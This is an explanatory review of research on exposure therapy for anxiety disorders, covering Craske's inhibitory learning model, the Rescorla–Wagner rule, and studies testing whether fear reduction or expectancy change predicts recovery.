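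One of the two parameters also helped predict treatment outcome. However, Portêlo and colleagues tested this only in the 15 women who had encountered the spider in several settings, and that sample is too small to establish a reliable predictor.

### From laboratory shocks to clinical fears

Fear created in a laboratory is only minutes or days old, and the experimenter knows exactly what caused it, which is rarely the case in therapy. Wong points out in *Spreading the reduction of fear* that treatment can almost never reproduce the original cue. For example, a therapist cannot present a survivor of child abuse with the perpetrator, and might work with other authority figures instead.

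Wong reviewed 39 studies of how far extinction spreads between similar cues. When participants had extinction with the original cue, their fear of similar cues usually fell too. When they had extinction with a similar cue, as patients usually do, the benefit spread poorly to the original and to other similar cues. Fear might return after therapy because a patient encounters a different dog or shop, even if little time has passed and the setting is the same.

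The ways patients differ from other people also vary. Steggles, Garner and Morriss (2025), in *Threat Acquisition and Extinction Differences*, found strong evidence that people with specific phobias react more to the threatening cue during extinction than people without an anxiety disorder. In panic disorder, the more reliable difference appeared during acquisition, when patients distinguished less clearly between the threatening and safe cues. For both disorders, differences appeared more often in self-reports than in bodily responses. Anderson and colleagues found evidence of greater spontaneous recovery in clinical groups, particularly people with PTSD, but mixed results for anxious people. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies' methods differed too much.

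In *Long-term exposure therapy outcome in phobia*, de Vos, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who learn extinction well in the laboratory benefit more from exposure, as they should if laboratory extinction captures what happens in therapy. Before treatment, 43 people with a spider phobia spent three days on conditioning, extinction and a recall test in a brain scanner. The researchers then randomly assigned 25 of them to a single session of exposure and 18 to muscle relaxation. Exposure reduced fear of spiders more than relaxation did, but none of the laboratory measures, including fear ratings, expectancy ratings and brain activity, predicted how exposure patients were doing a year later.

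A group of 25 is large enough to detect a strong link, but a modest one could easily be missed. Fagioli and colleagues cite some evidence for a link, from a study in which people with more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex early in extinction had a larger drop in public-speaking anxiety after exposure. That study measured anxiety after exposure, whereas de Vos and colleagues looked for a link with fear a year later.

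## The inhibitory learning model and the techniques it recommends

The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues set out the inhibitory learning model in 2008 to design exposure therapy around the laboratory finding that extinguished fear can return. They turned the model into a list of techniques in 2014, revised it in 2022, and now call it the inhibitory retrieval model. In their account, exposure leaves the original fear memory intact and adds a second memory, in which the cue does not lead to the feared outcome. Each time Ruth walks into a shop, the two memories compete, and her fear depends on which one she retrieves.

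Fear learning carries over to new places more readily than safety learning does. In *Maximizing Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders*, an interview for the Society for a Science of Clinical Psychology, Craske concludes that a therapist has to help the patient form a strong safety memory and retrieve it later in other places. A low distress rating at the end of a session is not good evidence that the patient has formed such a memory or will be able to retrieve it.

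### Performance and learning

In 2008, Craske and colleagues based this last point partly on research by the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, who distinguish how well people perform during practice from how much they learn. People practising a physical skill can improve a great deal in a session and retain little of it, or learn without visibly improving. Repeating one task under constant conditions produces quick gains and makes learners overconfident. Varied practice is harder and looks less successful, but people retain more of what they learn. The Bjorks call challenges that improve learning in this way "desirable difficulties". Staying in one situation until fear falls resembles constant practice.

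Craske adds in the interview that learning continues for hours and days after a session, while the new memory consolidates. A therapist can judge this learning better at the start of the next session, or a month after treatment, than at the end of the exercise. Fear usually falls during exposure, and she sees nothing wrong with that, but she wants therapists to plan each exercise around what the patient needs to learn rather than how to get rid of the fear.

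*Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* uses data from a trial in which patients with panic disorder or social anxiety disorder received one of two treatments. In the treatment aimed at fear reduction, patients rated their fear, repeated an exercise until the rating had halved or 45 minutes had passed, and then did exactly the same exercise at home.

In the inhibitory retrieval treatment, patients and therapists first worked out which cues and settings made the feared outcome seem more or less likely, a map called a nexus. Before each exercise, patients rated from 0 to 100 how likely their most feared outcome was. Afterwards they discussed what they had learned and rated how likely that outcome would be if they repeated the exercise. Their homework tested the same prediction with different cues in different settings.

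### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Several of the techniques come from a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It is the rule behind the calculation with the tone and the chamber in the previous section:

**Change in V = learning rate × (outcome − summed V)**

V is the cue weight from that calculation, summed over everything present. The outcome is again 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and the part in brackets is the prediction error.

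The table below applies the rule to a single exposure in which the feared outcome does not occur, with a learning rate of 0.3.

| What is present | Summed V | Change in each V | V of each feared cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feared cue at 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| One half-extinguished cue at 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Two half-extinguished cues at 0.4 each | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| One feared cue at 0.8 and a safety signal at −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.71 |

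A strongly feared cue loses more V than a weakly feared one, because the person expected more harm. When two half-extinguished cues appear together, their predictions add up, so each loses 0.24 instead of the 0.12 it would lose alone. A safety signal reduces the loss. If the queue has a V of 0.8 and Ruth's tranquilliser has a V of −0.5, she expects little harm and is only slightly surprised when she doesn't faint. The queue then loses 0.09 instead of 0.24. The tranquilliser's V also falls by 0.09, from −0.5 to −0.59, so she trusts it more.

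The rule can't explain the return of fear if the feared cue is the only cue in the calculation. Extinction then reduces V towards zero, and only another bad experience can raise it again. A change of place has no effect because the calculation doesn't include places. As in the earlier calculation, Paskewitz and colleagues address this by counting the setting as a cue, which also lets them explain reinstatement.

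Craske's model uses prediction error to work out when patients will learn most. This fits awkwardly with her view that the fear association survives extinction, because the original prediction-error rule treats extinction as unlearning. In models of this kind, fear also rises with summed associative strength (V), so a patient who is learning should become less afraid as the same exercise continues. Craske and colleagues argue that the fear people show is a poor guide to what they have learned. This is plausible, since bodily arousal has many causes, but the equation does not explain it.

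### Expectancy violation

The central technique is to maximize the gap between what patients predict and what happens. In 2014, Craske and colleagues described its use with Roberto, a 43-year-old father with OCD who had unwanted images of suffocating his baby son. He avoided being alone with his children and asked his wife to tell him what a good father he was.

In one exercise, Roberto rested his hand on his sleeping son's neck for ten minutes. Beforehand, he estimated an 80% chance that he would strangle his son, though he had also said he believed he would never harm his children. The therapist chose ten minutes because a shorter time did not make harm seem more likely to Roberto. Afterwards, Roberto wrote that his hand had never tightened and that he could be alone with his son without hurting him. He was to end each exercise once he had tested the prediction or reached the agreed goal,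 regardless of his distress.

The prediction also determines how far an exercise should go. Craske and colleagues give the example of someone who expects to faint if they drive five or more miles from home. A six-mile drive tests that prediction, but a two-mile drive hardly does, however frightening it is.

Patients have to predict an event rather than their own anxiety, because "I will be anxious" is likely to come true. Pittig, Heinig and colleagues (2022), in *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders*, point out that fear during exposure is the response to the cue, not the harm that the cue seems to predict. Their therapists accepted "I will get a heart attack and die" as a prediction but not "I will panic". If a patient said "I will go crazy", the therapist asked what that would look like, so that both could tell whether it had happened.

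Craske moved cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which patients question their anxious thoughts, from before the exposure to afterwards, because talking patients out of their fear beforehand would make the exercise less surprising. When Persons, her interviewer, objected that someone who expects a heart attack may refuse to take part, Craske agreed that therapists can go only as far as patients are willing to go. She also accepted that some reassurance is unavoidable, since patients know a therapist would not ask them to do anything dangerous.

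Patients also have to notice both the cue and the absence of harm, so distraction usually interferes with learning. An exception is someone who believes they will have a heart attack unless they constantly monitor their heartbeat, because turning their attention to a conversation tests that belief.

### Expectancy change and learning rate

A patient can be surprised without changing their mind. Pittig and colleagues separate these using three ratings of how likely the feared outcome is or whether it occurred:

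- **Expectancy violation** = expectancy before the exposure − what occurred.
- **Expectancy change** = expectancy before the exposure − expectancy for repeating it.
- **Learning rate** = expectancy change ÷ expectancy violation.

Suppose Ruth gives herself an 80% chance of fainting in the queue and does not faint. The violation is 80 points. If she then puts the chance at 40% for the next visit, the change is 40 points and her learning rate is 40/80, or 0.5. If she decides that she was lucky and still says 80%, her learning rate is 0. This learning rate is the same quantity as the one in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, except that the researchers calculate it from each patient's ratings instead of choosing a value.

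Pittig and colleagues analysed 8,484 records of exposure exercises. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations*, the average expectancy violation was 71% and the average expectancy change was 48%. The average learning rate was 65%, but a quarter of patients had rates below 50%. Greater expectancy change and higher learning rates predicted better outcomes, but the size of the violation did not.

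Mood may partly explain why some patients learn less from the same surprise. In the inhibitory retrieval arm of the trial comparing the two treatments, 41 patients reported their emotions over the previous month. Among those who began an exercise with a strong expectation of harm, patients with more negative emotion lowered that expectation less. Patients with little positive emotion also lowered it less, but this link was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for negative emotion. The questionnaire did not measure distress during the exercises, so the result doesn't show that fear in a session blocks learning.

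### Raising the expectation of harm

As patients improve, they expect less harm, and each exercise teaches them less. Two techniques raise the expectation again.

Deepened extinction combines cues that the patient has already practised with separately. For someone like Ruth, Craske and colleagues suggest drinking coffee to bring on bodily sensations, visiting a crowded shopping centre without coffee, and then drinking coffee there. The cues must predict the same outcome, which here could be fainting. Roberto's therapist later had him spend five minutes imagining strangling his son before resting his hand on the child's neck. He put the chance of harm at 90%, compared with 80% for the earlier exercise. The later exercise included an extra cue, so the higher rating does not mean that treatment was failing.

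The rule predicts that three cues at 0.4 will each lose 0.36 when combined, more than each would lose in a pair. But Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which combining three cues protected against renewal less well than combining two, and their models can't explain why.

In occasional reinforced extinction, the feared outcome sometimes happens. A patient with social anxiety might seek a few rejections, or do something embarrassing in public. A patient with panic disorder might take a drug such as yohimbine to bring on a panic attack in a feared place. Craske considers the technique best suited to social anxiety, because rejection is part of ordinary life, but rules it out for trauma. Afterwards, some of her experimental participants seemed "naturally blasé" about bad outcomes.

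The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains only part of this. If talking to strangers predicts rejection with a strength of 0.2, one rejection raises this to 0.44. The next friendly conversation then lowers it by 0.13, about twice as much as it would have before the rejection, but this leaves it at 0.31, higher than at the start. Craske and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Patients may learn that one rejection does not mean another will follow, or an occasional bad outcome may keep their attention on the cue.

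Paskewitz and colleagues developed the idea about attention to explain an experiment in which animals that still received some shocks early in extinction had less spontaneous recovery than animals that received them later or not at all. In their model, early shocks keep the animal's attention on the cue, so the cue loses more of its associative strength (V) and the animal attributes less of the safety to its surroundings. This would favour including bad outcomes early in treatment, but a rejection in the first week might persuade a patient to give up.

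### Removing safety behaviours

Roberto did his exercises without his wife nearby, because her presence made harm seem less likely to him. Craske and colleagues prefer that patients give up such protection at once, and recommend a gradual approach only as a way to keep people in treatment.

Whether something is a safety signal depends on what the patient believes about it. In the SSCP interview, Persons asks about someone who expects a fatal heart attack on a plane and carries a bottle of Xanax, a tranquilliser. Craske replies that the bottle does not matter if the person thinks the heart attack is just as likely with it as without it, but that it will interfere with learning if they believe it prevents panic and therefore the heart attack.

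This could help explain why studies of safety behaviours disagree. In one, people with contamination fears who used hygienic wipes after exposure had no more return of fear than those who did not. Craske and colleagues reply that the effect depends on how strong the safety signal is relative to the feared cue. In the example above, a signal at −0.1 instead of −0.5 would reduce the drop in V only from 0.24 to 0.21. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to disprove unless researchers measure, before the exercise, how much protection patients expect.

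A fall in fear can act as a safety signal. A patient who thinks panic will make them lose control may feel safe only once calm. If the therapist always waits for calm before ending the exercise, the patient never finds out what happens when fear stays high.

### Making the new memory easier to retrieve

The remaining conditioning techniques are meant to help patients recall what they have learned once treatment is over.

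**Variability** means changing the cues, the length of the exercises and the time between them. Craske sends socially anxious patients across the campus to ask 30 different people different questions, instead of repeating one question to similar people. Therapists may also take tasks from the fear hierarchy in random order, though they usually start with the easiest so that patients do not refuse. Varied practice may link the new safety memory to more reminders, or help patients find the general rule that holds across all the exercises. It also tends to keep fear higher during sessions. Craske and colleagues suggest that this may help too, since patients will later need to recall the safety memory in many emotional states.

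**Multiple contexts** are a form of variability meant to reduce renewal. Ruth might practise alone, in unfamiliar shops and at different times of day. In the earlier calculation, the tone kept a V of 0.50 after extinction because the chamber had come to signal safety. Extinction in a second chamber would reduce that V to 0.25, and in a third to about 0.13, because a new chamber does not yet signal safety and so does not protect the tone from further extinction. Craske and colleagues cite several experiments in which multiple contexts reduced renewal, but also two, one in rodents and one in people, in which they made no detectable difference.

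**Retrieval cues** remind patients of what they learned during exposure. Ruth could wear a wristband, or stop at the shop door and recall the queues in which she did not faint. But she might come to believe that the wristband keeps her safe, and it would then serve the same purpose as a tranquilliser. Craske and colleagues therefore recommend using cues sparingly and late in treatment. In one of their studies, a distinctive pen and clipboard did little to prevent renewal, but instructions to recall the exposure worked better in another.

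### Affect labelling and reconsolidation

Two further techniques come from other lines of research. In affect labelling, patients put their feelings into words without trying to change them. Ruth might say in the queue, "I'm scared, and I'm here." Brain-imaging studies suggest that labelling emotions activates part of the prefrontal cortex and reduces activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Describing the feeling may not be what matters, though. In one experiment, researchers paired spider pictures with unrelated words such as "bomb" and "war", and this also reduced people's skin response to the pictures a week later. A thesis, *Examination of the Benefits of Inhibitory Retrieval Strategies and Associated Mechanisms*, found that people showed less approach towards what they feared after affect labelling than after occasional reinforcement.

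The other technique is to show the patient the cue briefly about 30 minutes before the main exposure. The idea is that recalling a memory makes it changeable until the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. If so, exposure during that period might weaken the fear memory itself, which the rest of the model treats as permanent. Craske and colleagues note that the effect has not always replicated. Some researchers also obtained it by showing the cue after extinction instead of before, which suggests that showing the cue briefly strengthens the safety memory rather than changing the fear memory.

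### What the model implies about discomfort

Therapists who use these techniques tolerate high fear in their patients, and sometimes produce it, to test a prediction. For example, a patient may believe that they will collapse if fear lasts long enough, so the therapist needs to keep fear high long enough to test that belief. An hour of intense fear might not test the prediction of a patient who expects to be rejected.

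In 2008, Craske and colleagues described animal studies in which yohimbine, which increases adrenaline-like signalling in the brain, improved extinction. They added, however, that this does not make fear during extinction a measure of learning. A high distress rating is therefore no better than a low one as a sign that the exercise has worked. A patient can stay terrified for an hour and leave still expecting the feared outcome just as much as before.

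Craske also rejects the idea that patients should simply learn to live with fear. She tells them that exercises may be more distressing at first and that fear should eventually decline. If a patient won't attempt the most informative exercise, such as flying abroad alone without medication, the therapist looks for one they will attempt.

Jacoby and Abramowitz (2016), in *Inhibitory learning approaches to exposure therapy*, give further reasons not to make calm the goal of each session. Patients could conclude that anxiety is bad in itself and see a later surge as a sign of failure. They may also face a situation only because they expect the anxiety to pass, which turns exposure into a way of controlling anxiety. Jacoby and Abramowitz acknowledge that researchers know little about whether emphasizing fear reduction makes improvement less durable. They found that fewer than 20% of the studies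 in one analysis of OCD treatment reported follow-up results.

### Outcomes that no exposure can test

Exposure cannot disprove a prediction about damnation or about cancer in 20 years, so Craske suggests testing the patient's prediction about coping with uncertainty instead. The patient touches the door handle and finds out whether they can bear the uncertainty and get on with other tasks. Many patients expect uncertainty to be unbearable, so the result can surprise them.

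The answer has two weaknesses. Patients may correctly predict how bad the exercise will feel, in which case it won't surprise them much. The answer also brings the model back to predictions about distress, which Pittig and colleagues told therapists not to use because fear itself is not the outcome patients fear. Craske can reply that "I will be distressed" differs from "I will be unable to function", and that only the second predicts harm. That distinction works if the therapist defines in advance what being unable to function would look like.

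Hilleke and colleagues found that a decline in how much fear patients expected predicted improvement, but they concluded that symptoms could fall without violating patients' excessive fear expectations. Their patients had panic disorder with agoraphobia, so the finding may not apply to people with OCD who fear uncertainty.

Berg, Webler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extinction and beyond* that even a testable fear can have an untestable part. Someone like Roberto can learn that he does not harm his child, but no exercise can show him that thoughts of harming the child do not make him a terrible person.

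### Overlap with other theories

In the revised emotional processing theory, a new memory also competes with the old one. Craske sees much in common between her model and the part of Foa's theory about corrected meanings, but she disagrees with the part about fear reduction.

The overlap with cognitive therapy is at least as large. Cognitive therapists have long used behavioural experiments, in which patients state a belief and then test it. Craske says these therapists aim to correct a mistaken belief, whereas she aims to build a new memory that can outcompete the old one. But Persons mentions psychologist Chris Brewin's account of cognitive therapy, in which new beliefs also outcompete old ones for retrieval, and Craske agrees that the ideas are closely related.

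The two approaches differ more clearly in practice. Craske leaves cognitive restructuring until after exposure, and techniques such as deepened extinction and varied practice do not require patients to put a belief into words. A therapist using behavioural experiments would have no reason to present two spiders together or to take tasks in random order. These differences make the model testable, but they may be too small to have much effect on outcomes. In the PTSD studies in the dissertation *Great expectations*, applying the model's principles was not associated with better outcomes.

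### Change without extinction

Berg and colleagues treat OCD patients whose feared outcomes can't be tested and report that exposure often helps them anyway. They illustrate their method with a composite patient who has blasphemous thoughts, fears damnation and recites a prayer to prevent it. The therapist describes the thoughts and scenes of hell aloud while the patient refrains from saying the prayer, though the exercise doesn't show whether the patient will be damned.

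They propose two explanations. One is habituation in the strict sense, in which people react less to something unpleasant simply because they have met it many times. After enough repetitions, the patient may find the images bearable, which could surprise them and lead to extinction learning. The fall in distress would then come first and make the surprise possible, as Foa and Kozak might have expected. Craske and colleagues accept that habituation probably contributes to extinction, so the dispute is about how much it matters.

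The other explanation is that patients take in new information while they are afraid. After about five minutes, when fear is high, the therapist suggests that the patient's thoughts may show how much they love God and dread damnation, much as people near a cliff edge picture themselves falling because they want to stay safe. The patient restates this in their own words and repeats the exposure. The therapist avoids direct reassurance such as "You will not go to Hell".

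Craske would save such a conversation for after the exposure, since it could reduce the surprise. Berg and colleagues want it during the exposure, because they think an active fear memory is easier to change. They have only clinical experience to support this, and they propose trials of whether giving new information during exposure strengthens or weakens the treatment.

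## Studies that correlate patients' fear ratings with their recovery

Foa expects patients to recover better if their fear falls from one session to the next, while Craske considers falling fear an unreliable guide to learning. The simplest way to test these views is to record patients' fear during exposure, measure their symptoms later and correlate the two. Researchers have done this since at least 1970, mostly with small samples, and their results range from clear positive links to no link.

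### The pooled evidence

Rupp and colleagues combined 21 studies of this kind. Seventeen had data on initial fear activation, eight on between-session fear reduction, and only five on within-session fear reduction. Many studies yielded several correlations because researchers had measured fear or outcome in more than one way. For example, the 17 activation studies yielded 57 correlations. Correlations from the same patients are not independent, so Rupp and colleagues used a statistical method that accounts for this dependence.

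Larger falls in fear, within or between sessions, went with better outcomes, while initial activation had no confirmed link.

The five studies of within-session reduction had only about 23 patients each, and a correlation in a sample that small has to reach about .41 to be statistically significant. Pooling their 116 patients gives a more precise estimate, but the margin of error would still be roughly ±.2, even if all five studies were estimating the same true correlation. A pooled correlation of .3 could therefore reflect a true correlation anywhere from .1 to nearly .5.

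There is more evidence on between-session reduction, but it has another weakness. Researchers who calculate several correlations sometimes publish only the significant ones, which makes a link look stronger than it is. Rupp and colleagues found that this selective reporting had affected the results for between-session reduction and initial activation. With only seven correlations for within-session reduction, a check for the same bias would have been unlikely to find it.

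Even a reliable positive correlation would not show which of the two theories is right. Someone who learns that a feared event does not happen should eventually become less afraid, so the inhibitory learning model also predicts some link between fear reduction and recovery. Rupp and colleagues concluded that their results were equally consistent with emotional processing theory, the inhibitory learning model, and the simple idea that patients test their fears against reality.

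### Fear of heights

Baker and colleagues tested all three indicators in their 44 students with a fear of heights. In two sessions a week apart, each student approached a narrow gap in the wall around the roof of a six-storey car park and put one foot through it. The researchers then tested them at a different gap on the opposite side of the roof, once straight after the second exposure and again two weeks later. They measured improvement with a questionnaire about 20 high places and by peak distress and heart rate during the test.

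Neither initial activation nor within-session reduction predicted any of these outcomes, and within-session reduction never explained more than 4.7% of the variation in improvement. Between-session reduction was a better predictor. The table shows the share of variation in improvement that it explained beyond the other two indicators, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

| Between-session reduction in | Improvement in | Straight after treatment | Two weeks later |
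|---|---|---|---|
| Distress ratings | Questionnaire | 15.1%* | 3.9% |
| Distress ratings | Peak distress in test | 27.3%* | 18.7%* |
| Distress ratings | Heart rate in test | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Heart rate | Questionnaire | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Heart rate | Peak distress in test | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Heart rate | Heart rate in test | 30.7%* | 0.1% |

Falling distress predicted improvement in self-reported fear, and a falling heart rate predicted a lower heart rate later, but neither predicted improvement on the other measure. Two of the three significant links were no longer significant two weeks later. The early links may be partly an artefact of timing, because the first test came directly after the second exposure, and peak fear in that exposure was one of the two numbers used to calculate between-session change. A student who happened to be calm that day would have scored well on both the test and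 the between-session measure.

One link lasted until the test two weeks later, when students whose peak distress had fallen more between the two exposures still reported lower peak distress. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treated the results as a serious failure for emotional processing theory, and for within-session reduction in particular. That conclusion is a little too strong for a sample of 44 people, which will usually detect a correlation of .4 but will miss one of .26 more often than not.

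### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

Elsner and colleagues found a correlation of .26 between the fall in distress during the first exposure and later improvement in 110 patients with OCD, but almost none when patients repeated the exercise. The first-session correlation held when the researchers controlled for initial symptom severity and for ten other measures taken during exposure. It also held when they replaced the difference between two ratings with a slope fitted to all 16 ratings from the session.

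But the fall in distress did not predict which patients reached remission (symptoms below a clinical cut-off) after 20 sessions. Before the exercise, patients had predicted how distressed they would be at the end of it, which gave a measure of surprise. For every point by which they overestimated their distress on the 0 to 10 scale, their odds of remission doubled. In the identical second exercise, overestimating went with lower odds. Elsner and colleagues suggest that patients who still expected too much distress the second time had learned too little from the first.

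The explanation is plausible, but only 17 patients reached remission, and the researchers estimated the effects of 12 variables at once. With so few cases, the results could change a great deal if one or two patients had fared differently. The simple correlations are a better guide. Elsner and colleagues calculated 22 of them between exposure measures and the two outcomes. Four were significant, where chance alone would produce about one, and all four came from the first exercise. This is some reason to think the first exposure is more informative than its repetition.

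It doesn't show which theory is right about that exposure. A patient whose distress drops sharply often finishes calmer than expected, so the drop and the surprise partly reflect the same experience. Elsner and colleagues did not ask patients what harm they predicted, and surprise about harm is the kind that matters most in Craske's model.

Results from smaller OCD studies differ. In the 1988 study of 14 patients, only fear reduction between sessions correlated with a better outcome. In a more recent study of 41 people with contamination fears, which Elsner and colleagues cite, fear reduction within sessions correlated with improvement.

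### Children and adolescents

Results in young people are just as mixed. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, a systematic review of 29 studies, includes four that related fear reduction during sessions to outcome:

- **Waters and colleagues** followed 26 children with various anxiety disorders and found a correlation of .42 between within-session reduction and improvement. With so few children, the true value could be anywhere from about .04 to .69.
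- **Peterman and colleagues** followed 72 children with similar problems. Larger falls in fear within sessions went with slightly milder anxiety at the end of treatment (.20) and a year later (.17), but neither link was significant. Between-session reduction was unrelated to outcome.
- **Kircanski and Peris** studied 35 young people with OCD and found no significant link with within-session reduction, either at the end of treatment or three months later.
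- **Benito and colleagues** studied 111 young people with OCD. As the first section described, they found a link only after setting aside falls in fear that came from somebody trying to reduce it.

Peterman and colleagues also tested the halving rule. The correlation between meeting it and milder anxiety was .08 at the end of treatment and .05 after a year, so children whose exposures met the rule did about as well as the other children.

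Benito and colleagues' finding could explain why other researchers get inconsistent results. If a child calms down because a parent offers reassurance, the fear rating falls without the child learning that the danger was unreal. A simple before-and-after difference combines these falls with the ones that occur while the child stays in contact with the feared thing. By that measure, the OCD patient who imagined that he had frozen the urine on his arm would count as a success. The idea needs to be tested in a second sample, because the researchers arrived at it after a more conventional measure had failed to predict outcome in the same children.

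Benito and colleagues found no significant link between outcome and initial activation, how much fear varied, or the number or length of exposures, so their results do not support making sessions more distressing. Another study in the review, of 279 young people, found more improvement in those who spent more of their sessions on exposures they considered difficult. But therapists may offer difficult tasks to children who are already coping well, so this finding does not show that harder sessions cause more improvement.

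Studies also define the drop in distress differently. Kircanski and Peris measured it across different tasks in one session, while Elsner and colleagues measured it within a single task. The review found that no second study had replicated any significant result at the same time point with the same method.

### Fear activation, severity and dropout

Findings are mixed on whether patients with more fear during exposure improve more, as might be expected if fear has to be active for exposure to work. Some early studies of OCD, PTSD and specific phobias linked stronger fear activation to better outcomes, according to Richter and colleagues, but many others found no link. In two studies of panic disorder with agoraphobia, patients who reported more fear during exposure improved less. In one of them, with 34 patients, neither a racing heart nor signs of hyperventilation predicted outcome.

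Severity could explain a correlation between high fear during exposure and poor outcome. A patient with a severe disorder is likely to be more frightened in a supermarket and to have more symptoms left when treatment ends. High fear would then predict a poor outcome without causing it. Researchers can adjust for symptom scores at the start of treatment, but those scores measure severity imperfectly.

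*What happens in session does not stay in session* (2011), by Peter Norton's group at the University of Houston, reports similarly puzzling results from group exposure therapy for people with a range of anxiety disorders. Those with lower peak fear generally did better, and so, to a lesser extent, did those with greater activation and larger falls in fear.

A person who starts out calm can have both a low peak and high activation. Someone whose fear rises from 10 to 60 has a lower peak than someone whose fear rises from 50 to 80, but a larger rise. The first person may also have a milder disorder, with less anxiety outside the feared situation. If so, the ratings partly measure how ill people were when they arrived.

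The Houston study also found that people with less activation and a smaller fall in fear during the first exposure were more likely to drop out of treatment. People may decide that treatment is not for them if an exercise hardly stirs any fear or brings no relief. Alternatively, people who were already half-hearted about treatment may have held back during the exercise and dropped out for the same reason.

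If the first explanation is right, a fall in fear could help keep people in treatment even if they learn little from it. The finding also complicates studies that measure outcome only in patients who finish, because some of the patients whose fear fell least have already left, and their poor results are missing from the correlation.

### PTSD and the order of events

Most of these studies compare patients with one another to test whether those whose distress fell more ended up with fewer symptoms. A therapist usually wants to know whether a particular patient will be better next week because of how today's session went, and the answer to that question can differ. For example, one patient's distress might rise and fall a great deal in every session while she improves by three points a week, and another's might hardly move while he improves by one point a week. Comparing the two would link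 changeable distress to recovery, even if neither patient improved more after sessions in which their distress varied more than usual.

Kooistra, Hoeboer and colleagues (2024) separated these two questions in *Distress variability during exposure therapy and its relationship with PTSD symptom decline*. Their 86 patients had PTSD after physical or sexual abuse in childhood and received up to 16 sessions of prolonged exposure. Patients rated their distress every ten minutes during an hour of exposure and regularly filled out a symptom questionnaire at the start of a session. Their average symptom score fell from 54 to 31 out of 80 over the first 14 sessions.

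The researchers tested an idea from the inhibitory learning model, that it helps if distress varies during exposure. They measured variability as the standard deviation of the ratings in a session, roughly how far a typical rating lies from that session's average. Their statistical model predicted each symptom score from the patient's previous score and the variability in the session just before.

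Patients whose distress varied more across treatment improved more. But a session with unusually variable distress was not followed by a larger drop in symptoms at the next session, so there was no sign that the variability caused the improvement.

The standard deviation can be almost the same for two very different sessions. If one patient's seven ratings fall steadily from 80 to 20 in steps of ten, and another's alternate between 80 and 40 and finish at 80, the standard deviations are 21.6 and 21.4. But the first patient's distress ends 60 points below its peak, whereas the second's ends where it started, at its peak. In the study, variability and distress reduction correlated at .53. Kooistra and colleagues planned to test whether variability predicted anything beyond reduction, but the model with both measures did not produce a usable solution.

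Kooistra and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which their group found that a larger fall in a patient's distress during one session predicted a larger drop in PTSD symptoms by the next. This is among the best evidence for monitoring within-session reduction, because the fall in distress came first and each patient was compared with themselves. Stable differences between patients, such as how ill they were at the start, therefore cannot easily explain the result.

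The finding still doesn't show that the fall caused the improvement. A patient who sleeps well for a few nights might both settle more easily in the session and report fewer symptoms a week later. The finding also concerns only the next session, not the following year. Kooistra and colleagues cite a review of prolonged exposure studies, several of which found no link between in-session reduction and long-term outcome.

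### Expectancy change as a predictor

Under the inhibitory learning model, other measures may predict outcome better, and researchers have tested these mainly by correlation too. The largest study, by Pittig and colleagues, included 605 patients with panic disorder, agoraphobia, social anxiety disorder or several specific phobias. The researchers combined six symptom measures, two of them rated by clinicians, into a single outcome score.

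Their results are standardised coefficients, which resemble correlations but are adjusted for background factors, such as the number of disorders a patient had. The coefficient was .36 for learning rate (the share of the surprise that patients turned into a new expectation), .24 for expectancy change, and a non-significant .05 for expectancy violation. The background factors alone explained 7% of the variation in outcome. Adding learning rate raised this to 18%, while adding expectancy violation left it at 7%. Learning rate predicted improvement in each group of disorders, with coefficients from .23 to .36.

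Pittig and colleagues point out that comparing patients may be the wrong test of Craske's model, in which surprise produces learning, so the result for violation may conflict with the model less than it first appears to. A patient who is certain of having a heart attack on a bus can be surprised by up to 100 points, while one who thinks it an even chance can be surprised by only 50. The model predicts that either patient will learn more from a more surprising exercise, but not that the first will recover better than the second, since the first may have a more entrenched problem. In their data, patients whose average expectation of harm was higher did improve less.

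To allow for this, they controlled for average expectancy and calculated violation as a percentage of what each patient had expected. Violation still did not predict outcome. But they did not test the model's prediction that a given patient gains more from more surprising exercises.

A smaller study of public speaking, *Associations among threat prediction error, prediction change and anxiety*, did compare each person's responses across speeches. Adults whose social anxiety ranged from healthy to clinical levels gave about three speeches in each of two sessions, a week apart. People with a larger average change in their predictions became less anxious over the speeches, but the average size of the surprise made no difference. Each person was also less anxious after speeches that had changed their predictions more. These results agree with the larger study, though the smaller study measured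 anxiety about the speeches, not recovery from a disorder.

Expectancy change has some of the same weaknesses as fear reduction. Pittig and colleagues measured patients' new expectations right after the exercise and had no symptom scores between sessions, so they could not tell whether expectations changed before symptoms did. Patients who were already recovering may have found it easier to lower their predictions. People with more negative emotion revise their expectations less, as described in the previous section, and they may also recover less for other reasons.

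Hilleke and colleagues found that a decline in expected fear predicted improvement, and at follow-up this held for every measure. A similar doubt applies here, because expecting less fear of a bus ride is close to being a sign of recovery itself, so it is not surprising that it predicts recovery. The average gap between expected and experienced fear stayed the same throughout.

Thaon de Saint André, Heinig and colleagues (2025), in *Same same but different*, found that expectancy change and fear reduction are only weakly associated in patients with anxiety disorders and contribute differently to treatment outcome. For example, a patient can finish an exercise still shaking but convinced that no heart attack will follow.

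### Why correlations can be too low or too high

Some of the weak results may come from poor measurement. The fall in fear is the difference between two ratings, and each contains some error. A patient may round to the nearest ten, forget what 60 meant last time or peak between two questions from the therapist. With error in both measures, the correlation a researcher observes is smaller than the true one:

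**Observed r = true r × √(reliability of fear measure × reliability of outcome measure)**

Reliability here is the share of the differences between patients' scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. If the true correlation were .40, and the reliability were .5 for the fear measure and .8 for the outcome measure, the researcher would find a correlation of about .25. Taking more ratings over more sessions should bring the observed correlation closer to the true one.

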